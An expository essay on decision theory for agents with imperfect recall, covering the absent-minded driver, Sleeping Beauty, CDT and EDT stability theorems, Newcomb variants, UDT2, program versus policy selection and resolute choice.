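If the driver adopted one of these new plans, his beliefs would have to change too, because a driver who exits more often reaches the second junction less often. The only plan a thirder would not revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. For a halfer, it is to continue with probability 1/2. Evaluated in the bar, these plans are worth about 1.19 and 1.25 respectively, both less than 4/3.

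Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which beliefs are right, but they noticed that a halfer can lose money predictably. Suppose Sleeping Beauty is offered a bet at each awakening that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A halfer who considers each bet by itself expects to gain five cents and accepts. On tails she accepts twice, so her expected total is 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45.

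### What the driver controls

In the calculation with α, the driver chooses p for the junction he is at and for any junction still to come. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view he can determine only what he does at the junction where he is, and he has to take his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 there, and has the thirder's α of 3/5:

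exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Exiting and continuing are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. With the halfer's α of 2/3, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would depart from the plan. This way of removing the paradox therefore works only with thirder beliefs.

Others reached the same plan by different arguments. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) sort the responses to their example by what each author lets the driver control. Gilboa treats him as two separate agents, either of whom may act first. Their game has an equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3. It also has one, worth 2, in which one agent exits and the other continues, but no actual driver could bring this about. Halpern has the driver reconsider only at the first junction. Lipman describes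 a driver who controls his later choices and ends up exiting with probability 5/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw no compelling reason to accept any of these assumptions as the only correct one. If the driver changes his mind now and will face an identical situation later, why should he assume he won't change it again? They wrote that they were still confused about how to resolve the example.

Grove and Halpern pointed out that even a driver who keeps to the best plan values it differently on the road. In the bar, the trip is worth 4/3 to him. At a junction, a thirder values it at 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6. He would therefore refuse an offer of 4/3 to give up the trip, although in the bar he thought that offer fair and already knew then that he would reach a junction.

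An updateless agent doesn't need α. Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) asks why the driver shouldn't recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out. Dai writes the trip as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure at each junction with a random string as input. The agent works out that the average payoff is highest if it exits on a third of the possible strings, and does so. Dai presents this as the UDT1 solution, but choosing the strings on which to exit means choosing a mapping from inputs to outputs, which is policy selection. In the comments, Dai admits that the method doesn't seem very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first junction.

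### Taylor's theorem

A causal thirder had no reason to depart from the driver's best plan. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) gives the general result. SIA stands for the self-indication assumption, which here amounts to the thirder's way of weighting states. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the world moves from state to state until it reaches a final state, which has a utility. In each state before that, the agent sees an observation and acts, remembering nothing of what came before.

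For a given policy π, let N(s) be the number of times the agent expects to be in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility if the agent takes action a in s this once and follows π at all other times. On observing x, a CDT agent with thirder beliefs gives each action the score:

Σₛ N(s) × Q(s, a)

The sum runs over the states in which the agent would see x. Dividing by the total number of visits would turn the N(s) into probabilities without changing which action scores highest. A policy π is stable if every action it sometimes takes on x has the highest score for x. The theorem is that every policy with the highest ex ante expected utility is stable.

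To see why, suppose a policy sometimes takes action b on x, although action a has a higher score. Shifting a small probability ε from b to a adds about ε × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) to the expected utility for each visit to a state s that shows x, and the policy visits s N(s) times on average. Summed over these states, the gain is about ε times the difference between the two scores. This is positive, so the original policy was not the best.

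The driver's expected number of visits is 1 for the first junction and p for the second. Continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3p at the first junction and worse by 3 at the second. Weighting these differences by expected visits gives (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the derivative of the expected payoff, 4p − 3p², and equals zero at p = 2/3. The derivative contains the same visit counts that a thirder uses as weights, which is a point in favour of thirding, but only for an agent that supposes a single act at a time.

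Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the result in 1997, using the same argument from derivatives, and they credited discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. Aumann, Hart and Perry also give the result. Their companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, repeats that what is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. Taylor's post connects the result to updateless decision theory.

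The proof uses small shifts in probability, so the agent must be able to randomise. A driver who can't randomise has no stable policy. If he plans to continue, exiting looks better, as before. If he plans to exit, he knows he is at the first junction, where continuing once and exiting at the next would take him home.

### Stable policies that are not the best

The converse of the theorem is false. Change the payoffs to 1 for exiting at the first junction, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for passing both. A policy of continuing with probability p is now worth 1 − p + 2p², and the weighted advantage of continuing is 4p − 1. Three policies are stable:

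| Chance of continuing | Expected utility ex ante | Weighted advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

A driver who always exits is certain that he is at the first junction. If he continued this once, he would arrive at the second junction, exit there as usual and get 0. So he exits and gets 1, although always continuing would give him 2. Continuing with probability 1/4 is the worst policy, but it is also stable, because the driver is then indifferent between exiting and continuing.

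Conitzer gives an example in which a causal agent does worse than she could even though her beliefs are not mistaken. Experimenters wake Beauty three times, with no coin toss, and each time she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Halfers and thirders agree that each day has probability 1/3. Suppose she is sure that her presses on the other two days match each other. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises her total from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing it today raises her total from nothing to $100. A causal agent therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200.

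If Beauty can randomise, her best policy is to press Right with probability of about 0.15, a policy worth about $221. It is stable, as the theorem requires, but always pressing Right is also stable.

Conitzer also identifies a class of problems, called additive games, in which this can't happen. In these games, each act contributes its own amount to the total and doesn't affect what the agent will see later. A CDT thirder always gets the highest expected total in additive games, while a CDT halfer sometimes doesn't. Simple bets on the coin are additive, which helps explain why arguments from betting tend to favour thirders.

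### The matching result for EDT

With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a driver who follows EDT would not keep to "always exit". He treats continuing now as evidence that he continues at every junction, so he compares 2 for continuing with 1 for exiting. In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld gives a parallel theorem that an EDT agent with halfer beliefs would also not depart from the ex ante best policy.

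If an agent observes x on k occasions in a run of events, a halfer gives each occasion 1/k of the run's probability. An evidential agent supposes that it takes the same action on all k occasions, so every share has the same utility, and the shares add up to the run's full probability. The chance of observing x at least once can't depend on what the agent does when it observes x. The agent therefore ranks its options on x exactly as it would have ex ante, with the rest of its policy held fixed. With the original payoffs, the driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected utility is again 4p − 3p².

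This fails with thirder beliefs. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, pengvado calculated that if α = 1/(1 + p) and the driver chooses p for both junctions at once, his expected payoff is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. As pengvado explained, the formula counts each trip through both junctions twice, although each trip gives only one payoff. So CDT supports the best policy only with thirder beliefs, and EDT only with halfer beliefs.

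Oesterheld's result is weaker when there are several possible observations, because the agent considers each one separately. In the LessWrong wiki's coin game, where an agent and its simulation see opposite sides of a coin, "always take $10" passes the test although "always take $20" is worth twice as much. Another commenter objected that discarding the runs without x was useless at best and at worst prevented coordination between agents that see different things. Oesterheld agreed about the coordination problem but saw no good evidential way to solve it, since an agent may prefer different policies after different observations. Oesterheld also warned that the theorem fails if the agent treats its action on one observation as evidence about its action on another.

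### Psy-Kosh's problem

Nobody forgets anything in a puzzle that a LessWrong contributor known as Psy-Kosh devised. Ten people, who all want a charity to receive as much as possible, sit in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of them at random becomes a "decider", and on tails nine of them do. Each person learns whether she is a decider but not how many others there are. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser donates:

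| | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing.

Before the toss, a policy of "yea" is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 and a policy of "nay" is worth $700, so the ten would agree on "nay". Then one of them learns that she is a decider. This had probability 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails, so she now assigns probability 0.9 to tails. If she supposes that all deciders answer alike, "yea" is worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, against $700 for "nay". Every decider reasons the same way, so the group abandons the better plan of answering "nay".

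Her 0.9 comes from ordinary Bayesian updating, and she should use it to bet on the coin. A halfer's argument doesn't apply to her, because she might well not have become a decider, so learning that she is one gives her evidence about the coin. But on tails, nine people each observe "I am a decider", and each counts the full $1,000 as the result of her own answer. If each counted only an equal share of the donation, "yea" would be worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" would be worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These figures are in the same ratio as $550 and $700.

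A causal decider considers changing only her own answer. If she expects the others to say "nay", saying "yea" is worth 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $100 = $10 and saying "nay" is worth $700, so she says "nay". The group's best plan is therefore stable, as in Taylor's theorem. But if she expects the others to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 to her and "nay" only $70, so the inferior plan is also stable.

Only deciders make a choice, so ranking policies gives the same result as ranking answers. As in counterfactual mugging, whether an agent says "yea" or "nay" depends on whether it updates.

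### Newcomb's problem from inside the prediction

A predictor might work by simulating the agent. The agent would then make the same observation twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes, and couldn't tell which was which. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea can make CDT agree with the best policy.

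Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem gives probability 0.5 to being the predictor's simulation and cares about how much the real agent receives. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which adds $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing, counting only what the choice causes, is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

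The agent's beliefs are harder to settle when the predictor is right 75% of the time. Suppose she tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. The agent then makes one choice on heads and two on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives 1/4. With $1,000,000 at stake, the thirder and the halfer each take one box. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, one-boxing would be worth $1,875 ex ante and two-boxing $1,625. The thirder would still take one box, because a 1/3 chance of gaining $2,500 is worth more than a 2/3 chance of gaining $1,000. The halfer would take both boxes, because a 1/4 chance of gaining $2,500 is worth less than a 3/4 chance of gaining $1,000.

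Not everything that depends on an agent's policy runs exact simulations of it. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora wakes twice without remembering the other awakening, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability:

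F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is exactly what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening and then, with probability 5/6, did what the majority did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and give probability 6/7 to being simulated. Three policies are then stable: never cooperating (worth about 2.08 to her), cooperating with probability 0.36 (about 1.68) and cooperating with probability 0.88 (about 2.19). These include both the best and the worst of all her possible policies.

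An exact model of this kind exists only for certain polynomials, but the main theorem covers many more cases. It requires the dependence to be differentiable, so that a small change in the agent's policy produces a roughly proportional change in whatever depends on it. Then there are self-locating beliefs under which CDT would not depart from the ex ante best policy. In these beliefs, the agent weights each state by how often it expects the state to occur, as a thirder does, and by how strongly behaviour there responds to small changes in its policy.

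These are strange beliefs to have about oneself. In another version of the twins' problem, Dorothea gives probability 5/6 to being one of Theodora's awakenings, even though nobody is simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. To form such beliefs, the agent may also have to ignore what it sees. If the twins wore shoes of different colours, and Dorothea looked at hers and ruled out being Theodora, CDT could again depart from the best policy.

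The approach fails when the prediction depends discontinuously on the agent's probabilities. Suppose a predictor can read these probabilities and fills the opaque box if and only if the agent will take one box with a probability of at least 1/2. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is worth $1,000,500 in expectation. A CDT agent that randomises must find its two actions equally good. If it is the real agent, it gains $1,000 by taking two boxes, so it needs just enough belief that it is part of the prediction to offset this gain. If the prize were $2,000,000, the best policy would be the same, but those beliefs would no longer make the two actions equally good. Cooper and colleagues don't allow self-locating beliefs to depend on the payoffs, so no set of beliefs can work for both prizes.

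They prove the stronger result that in some problems with a jump, no acceptable beliefs make the best policy stable. To be acceptable, beliefs must give some probability to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist, treat the agent's choice as making a difference there, and give no probability to situations that can't occur.

### The cost of finding a good policy

Stability is a weaker standard than optimality, but it is easier to meet. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) bring together results on how hard each kind of policy is to compute for agents that forget. They are partly interested in artificial agents. For example, an agent that is tested in simulation before release may be unable to tell whether it is in the test, or to know what it did there.

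An agent that forgets nothing can find its best policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a single agent that forgets, the results for close approximations are:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether some policy reaches a given expected utility | NP-complete |
| Find a policy that is stable for EDT | PLS-complete, if the number of actions per observation is bounded |
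| Find a policy that is stable for CDT | CLS-complete |

Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists. PLS and CLS are classes of search problems in which a solution always exists and the task is to find a point that no local change improves. Researchers believe that CLS is the smaller and easier of the two. If a rougher approximation is acceptable, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy that is stable for CDT. Finding the best policy is still NP-hard with that approximation, even for an agent with one possible observation that occurs at most twice. The problem is hard, for example, for a driver with two junctions and a long enough list of actions. Finding a policy that is stable for EDT is just as hard for him, because with a single observation those policies are exactly the best ones.

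Every best policy is stable for EDT, and every policy that is stable for EDT is stable for CDT. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning is more suitable for agents with limited computing power because it takes less computation. But the policy it finds can be much worse than the best one. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and can tell the two choices apart, but forgets the first before it makes the second. It gets 1 for going left both times, 1,000 for going right both times and nothing for a mixture. Going left both times is stable for both CDT and EDT, and would still be stable if going right both times were worth a million.

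## Choosing over programs, and what choosing over policies costs

A policy records what an agent would do on each observation, but not how the agent works this out, how long it takes, or what its code looks like. Many programs can compute the same policy, and usually it makes no difference which one the agent runs. It does matter if somebody responds to the code itself, for example by reading it, deciding whether to run it, or copying it somewhere else. Whoever chooses the agent's code may then need to rank programs rather than policies.

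### Two programs with one policy

Wei Dai gave two examples in an April 2010 email, later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. One is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has answered "one box" by then. The agent itself can run for 10²⁰⁰ steps. A program that answers "one box" at once gets the million, but a program that gives the same answer after 10¹⁵⁰ steps gets an empty box, even though both programs have the same policy.

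In the other example, the agent picks one of a million boxes. Omega has spent 10¹⁰⁰ steps predicting the choice, using every shortcut he could find, and has put $1 million in every box except the predicted one. The agent has only slightly more time than Omega had. A program that simply outputs "box 7" gets nothing, but one that reaches box 7 by a calculation Omega couldn't finish or shorten almost certainly gets the money. Dai was replying to Nesov, who wanted to describe the environment as a function of the agent's strategy rather than its source code, which isn't possible in these two problems.

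Selection can have the same effect. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski imagines a creator who inspects an agent's code and runs it only if the creator can predict that it will plant flowers. If two programs would both plant flowers but the creator can follow the code of only one, the creator runs only that one.

A formula can maximise over programs and still amount to policy selection. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) recasts FDT as a search for the program π that maximises Env(π), where the environment Env is itself a program that takes π as input. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Env runs π twice, once for each twin, and returns 10 if π cooperates and −5 if it defects. Env uses only π's outputs, so any two programs with the same policy get the same score. *coherent care* builds this restriction into its definition of a decision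 problem, which may call the decision procedure any number of times but may not read its source code. The ranking of programs can differ from the ranking of policies only if the environment does something with the code besides running it to get its outputs.

### The weird random Newcomb problem

In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, it matters whether we suppose that a given program answers differently or replace it with another program. The problem uses a huge but finite set of N programs, each with its own number. Each program takes two numbers as inputs and answers "one box" or "two boxes". Omega picks a program at random from the set and runs it with the program's own number as both inputs. If it answers "one box", Omega puts $1,000,000 in the first box; otherwise he leaves that box empty. The second box always holds $1,000. The player's program, also from the set, receives its own number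 and the number of the program Omega picked, and its answer decides whether the player takes one box or both.

Suppose the program finds that the two numbers are equal. Omega has then run the same program on the same input, so the situation looks like the ordinary Newcomb problem. The program gets $1,000,000 if it answers "one box" and $1,000 if it answers "two boxes".

A programmer who has to decide which program to enter sees it differently. Compare Match, which answers "one box" if the numbers are equal and "two boxes" otherwise, with Both, which always answers "two boxes":

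| Omega picks | Match wins | Both wins |
|---|---|---|
| Match | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| another program that fills the box | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| another program that leaves it empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Match and Both belong to the set whichever one the programmer enters, so the entry doesn't affect how often Omega fills the box. Entering Both is never worse than entering Match, and it wins $1,000 more in the one case in N where Omega picks Match. The programmer should therefore enter Both.

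One commenter put the conflict down to updating: only after conditioning on equal numbers is Omega a perfect predictor. That explains part of it. Crossing the two kinds of supposition with updating and not updating gives:

| | Given equal numbers | Averaged over Omega's picks |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose that this program answers differently | one box, by $999,000 | one box, by $999,000/N |
| Enter a different program | one box, by $999,000 | two boxes, by $1,000/N |

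The two rows still give different answers in the right-hand column, where nobody updates. Supposing that a given program answers "one box" means supposing that the set contains one more program that fills the box. A programmer who picks from the set can't change how many of its programs fill the box. As another commenter put it, the intuition for one-boxing "is cheating a little".

The post's author thought updateless theories agreed with the programmer's choice, and became less confident in them as a result. But in McAllister's formula for UDT1.1, the agent supposes that its own algorithm implements a different mapping, and that supposition belongs in the top row. On that reading, an agent that ranks policies takes one box, while an agent that ranks programs takes two.

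Several readers thought the puzzle too artificial to matter, since N is so large that even a slight link between a program's answers and its chance of being the player would outweigh $1,000/N. One also pointed out that with so many programs, the numbers might be too long for a program to compare before it ran out of steps. The author accepted this and suggested telling the program only whether the numbers match.

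### UDT2

Wei Dai proposed ranking programs in January 2011 to deal with agents that accidentally work out each other's choices. For example, two UDT1 or UDT1.1 agents might play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ steps to decide and agent B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of each option, B is likely to simulate A and so prove what A does. B then treats A's choice as settled and defects.

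To fix this, Dai has A turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. Even if B has proved that A will become K, B can also prove that K will defect unless B becomes K too. So a UDT2 agent ranks both the programs it could become and the number of steps to spend before becoming one.

The theory has no exact formulation. Dai suggested interrupting the agent's "mathematical intuition" at intervals and querying it, for every program T, about what would follow if the agent became T at that moment on input X. One of these programs amounts to "think for longer and ask again". The agent takes the best T and returns T(X). Dai said it was "not entirely clear" how to make this precise, and had grown unhappy with the idea by the time of the repost.

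UDT2's successes are also mostly conjectural. Dai thought it would solve both of the Newcomb variants above, but left out the details. In the number-assignment problem, the copies would both become "A on 1, otherwise B" if each believes that the other tends to become the same thing it does. Dai found that belief reasonable to assume, but UDT2 doesn't supply it. So the "programs" entry in riceissa's table describes a proposal more than a finished theory.

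### Wyeth's three theories

Cole Wyeth draws a similar three-way distinction in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. An action theory is about which action is best for an agent treated as separate from the rest of the world. A policy theory is about which policy is best if the environment can respond to the policy directly. An agent theory is about which agent would be best to build, given that the agent is a physical part of the world with limited computing power.

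Wyeth sorts theories by how much of the agent is visible to the environment, so these categories don't line up with the variable under the argmax. Wyeth counts FDT as a policy theory, although its main formula ranks actions. EDT also counts as one at least some of the time, because it has the two sequential versions that Everitt and colleagues describe.

Wyeth finds it odd that policy theories assume the environment can see the policy but not the program. One answer is that the environment simulates the program, which reveals what it does without anyone having to understand the code. But Wyeth thinks causal and evidential agents then behave alike, because a causal agent that may be inside the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. If Omega reads the agent's neurons instead, that reason disappears, and it is unclear which patterns of neurons he would reward.

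Agent theory avoids the odd assumption but gives up generality. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth notes that the best program for one computer may not even run on another. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring formalize the theory by treating the agent as a string of bits on a computer's tape and looking for the best way to set them. Wyeth sees no reason to expect the same answer for different kinds of computer. Agent theory also offers little to people, who can't rewrite their brains. Wyeth would start from action theory and correct it where its assumptions fail.

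### How many policies there are

An agent with |A| actions and |X| possible observations has |A|^|X| policies. The 1,024 policies in the fire-alarm example come from only two yes-or-no decisions. They include checking for smoke only if there is no report, and calling the fire department if no smoke is visible.

According to the textbook section *Policies*, a yes-or-no decision that depends on n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible observations and so 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Five facts allow about 4.3 billion rules, and six allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Nobody has to go through them all if the best action for each observation can be found separately. But this is guaranteed to work only under the conditions that make action selection and policy selection agree, so the number of rules can become a serious problem in the cases where ranking policies might change what the agent does.

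The number of possible policies grows when the agent acts more than once. A mapping from one observation to one action can't by itself describe an exchange in which the agent answers, the environment reacts, and the agent answers again. Wei Dai's theories avoid this problem because their input includes the agent's memories, so the agent can use the same mapping again with a longer history.

The drawback of choosing over policies is that each policy must specify an action for every history. With two possible observations and two actions in each round, there are 2 histories at the first decision and 8 at the second, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, as in the fire-alarm example. A third round adds 32 histories and brings the total to 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion policies. Many of these differ only in what they do after actions they would never take, but counting such duplicates once still leaves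 16,384.

A short program can describe a policy that would otherwise need an enormous table, which is one practical reason to search over programs. But there are infinitely many programs, and some never halt. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* acknowledges that trying them all is intractable and that agents simulating one another may never finish.

### How early to fix the policy

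An agent can learn things by computing, without observing anything. If it thinks for long enough before choosing a policy, it may work out the fact that an updateless agent was supposed to leave open. Demski proposes that the agent choose its policy after only a little thought.

The proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Write Pₙ for its probabilities at stage n. The agent first runs the inductor to a much earlier stage f(n), for example log n, and uses those rough probabilities to pick a policy. It then runs the inductor on to stage n and applies the policy to the result. Without some technical details, the formula is:

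(argmax over π ∈ Π of Σₒ P_f(n)(o | POLICY = π) × U(o))(Pₙ)

Here the "observation" is Pₙ, everything the agent has worked out by stage n. The agent chooses π without conditioning on Pₙ, so it is updateless about whatever it learns between stages f(n) and n. But it has already updated on anything it knew at f(n).

In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent has enough computing power to simulate Newcomb's predictor. By the time it decides, it knows whether the opaque box is full, and taking both boxes looks better. If it fixes its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce that step, its best policy is to one-box, and the predictor fills the box. An agent using this method also pays Omega in counterfactual mugging when a hard calculation replaces the coin, as long as the agent can't finish the calculation by stage f(n).

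How well the method works then depends on f. If the agent fixes its policy too early, its probabilities are still chaotic and it may choose a silly policy. If it waits too long, it already knows how the coin landed. A slower-growing f covers more cases but takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski offers no rule for choosing f and calls the method a "dirty trick". *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier sketch of the idea, raises the same question of how early the agent's probabilities can be trusted for choosing a policy.

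Richard Ngo suggested adding another layer, in which an even earlier stage decides how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that each extra layer protects against learning too much but leaves the first choice to a selector that knows even less. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent would already have to know which information it wanted to update on. His argument against a formula that works everywhere is convincing, but it doesn't rule out an f that does well on the problems an agent is likely to meet.

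Even a good choice of f doesn't help with Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but if the agent crosses only as one of its random experiments to learn, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches a proof that, for any f that keeps growing, the agent eventually refuses to cross. The agent also has to follow the policy it picked, and can't improve it by thinking longer unless the policy happens to allow revision.

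### Actions an agent may be unable to perform

John Pollock's argument for choosing policies doesn't involve predictors, copies or source code. *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock 2002) starts from someone who would rather go to a film than stay at home with a book, but can get there only by bus and thinks there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected utility of going to the film averages over what happens if the person goes, so the chance that a strike will prevent the trip doesn't lower it.

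Ranking attempts, such as "try to go to the film", doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can't always try. For example, someone who has just watched a wooden block burn to ash can't try to paint it red.

Nor is it enough to multiply the value of trying by the chance of being able to try. Suppose you get $10 whatever you do. Action a would bring another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Action b is certain to bring another $1. Multiplying gives 0.5 × $20 = $10 for a and $11 for b, although a is clearly the better choice. The mistake is to discount the $10 that you would get anyway. Pollock therefore discounts only what trying adds:

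value(a) = P(can try a) × [EU(try a) − EU(do nothing | can try a)]

This gives $5 for a and $1 for b. The last term is calculated on the assumption that you can try, because being able to try may itself be good news. For example, if you can turn over a $20 bill only after winning it in a lottery, EU(try) is $20, even though turning it over adds nothing.

Pollock then proves that ranking actions by this measure is the same as ranking policies of the form "try a if you can, and otherwise do nothing" by their ordinary expected utility. In the example, the policy for a is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15, and the policy for b is worth $11. On this view, even choosing an ordinary action means adopting a small policy with two possible observations, "I can try" and "I can't".

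Comparing these policies takes little computation. The second observation always leads to doing nothing, so there is only one policy per action. A larger set could include a better policy. If you find out in time that you can't try a, "try a if you can, and otherwise do b" is worth $15.50.

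## Whether to act on the best policy once the observation is in

Pollock's small policies are easy to follow, because people who find that they can try an action still have good reason to try it. Other policies involve a sacrifice. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose policy is to pay must hand over $100 after learning how the coin landed, when paying can no longer gain it anything. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would pay.

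Both sides mostly agree that an agent able to commit itself irrevocably to a future course of action would commit to paying before the toss. Those who favour choosing a policy without updating think that an agent without this ability should pay anyway. Their opponents think the example only shows how useful the ability would be.

### Gauthier's farmers

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ripe next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the neighbour will help only if she expects help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, doesn't care about her, and is bad at lying. Once she has helped him, he would only lose by helping her. She can work this out, so each harvests alone.

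Suppose her help is worth 5 to him and helping her costs him 3. If he is someone who returns help, he ends up with 2, and if he isn't, he gets no help and ends up with 0. But once she has helped, he ends up with 2 if he returns the favour and 5 if he doesn't. As in transparent Newcomb, his policy affects how likely he is to make the observation he has to act on.

Gauthier thinks the farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, so he should ask which whole course of action would achieve that. He would benefit most from giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. He could do both, but he can't *choose* them together, because to give a sincere assurance he must intend to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and this is his reason for helping.

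Gauthier rejects the reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do. He argues that being rational doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that a lack of strength or talent does. He concludes that if people who succeed in acting on their reasons can expect to do worse by their own aims, the account of their reasons needs changing. But he concedes that because people deliberate at different times, it is impossible to guarantee that acting on one's reasons will always make one's life go as well as possible.

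*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) discusses Gauthier's argument about deterrence, which has the same structure. Intending to retaliate may prevent an attack, although retaliating after one would only add to the damage. Gauthier argues that the intention is rational because forming it maximises expected utility, and that if the intention is rational, so is carrying it out. Much of the later dispute is about the second claim.

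### Resolute choice

The farmer's problem is one of many in which each choice seems sensible by itself but the series of choices serves a person badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls these dynamic choice problems. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen takes up economist Robert Strotz's distinction between myopic and sophisticated choosers and defends a third kind, the resolute chooser.

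Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, illustrates the difference with an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. A myopic chooser goes without thinking ahead, and drinks. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and stays at home. A resolute chooser plans to go without drinking, and keeps to the plan because it was her plan. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, describes a milder case, in which someone plans to watch one episode of a show during a coffee break and then wants to watch another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she stops after one episode without the expense or trouble of a device to make her stop.

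In these cases the result depends on whether the agent ranks single acts or whole plans, not on how she updates, because her preferences change but she doesn't learn anything important. Ranking plans has a drawback here, which Meacham acknowledges. Suppose that an evening at the bar is worth 1 if the alcoholic stays sober and −10 if she drinks, and that staying at home is worth 0. The best plan is to go and stay sober. If she ranks only the act of going, she should go only if the chance that she will drink is below 1/11. If she ranks plans, that chance doesn't affect the ranking, because the value of each plan assumes that she carries it out. Under Meacham's own theory, she should therefore go to the bar even if she thinks she would probably drink.

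This objection does apply to choosing policies. An agent could meet it by considering only policies it would carry out, as Everitt and colleagues' time-consistency requirement does. But it would then give up the policies that a resolute chooser would follow and a sophisticated one would not.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

McClennen's and Gauthier's agents have usually made a plan or given an assurance at some earlier time. Meacham's theory does without this. An agent should do what it *would have* bound itself to do, even if it never considered the matter. In the notation used for the other theories, the agent ranks policies by:

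CoEU(π) = Σₒ P₀(o | π) × U₀(o)

CoEU stands for "cohesive expected utility", and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The theory has two versions, because the supposition that the agent follows π can be evidential or causal. A policy here assigns an act to every combination of current probabilities, current utilities and available acts. What the agent has learned therefore affects which act it performs, but not how it evaluates the policies. The theory combines policy selection with updatelessness, which makes it close to UDT1.1, but it doesn't use the logical counterfactual.

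Meacham developed the theory in reply to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They describe an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers Eve all the pieces, one at a time, within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, starting with 1/2, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking the piece on offer makes her better off whatever she does about the others, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

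A policy of taking only the first 100 pieces is worth almost 1. (Taking 101 is slightly better, so there is no best policy, and Meacham allows an agent to choose any option close enough to the limit.) Eve learns nothing useful as she goes along, so this argument for ranking policies does not depend on updating.

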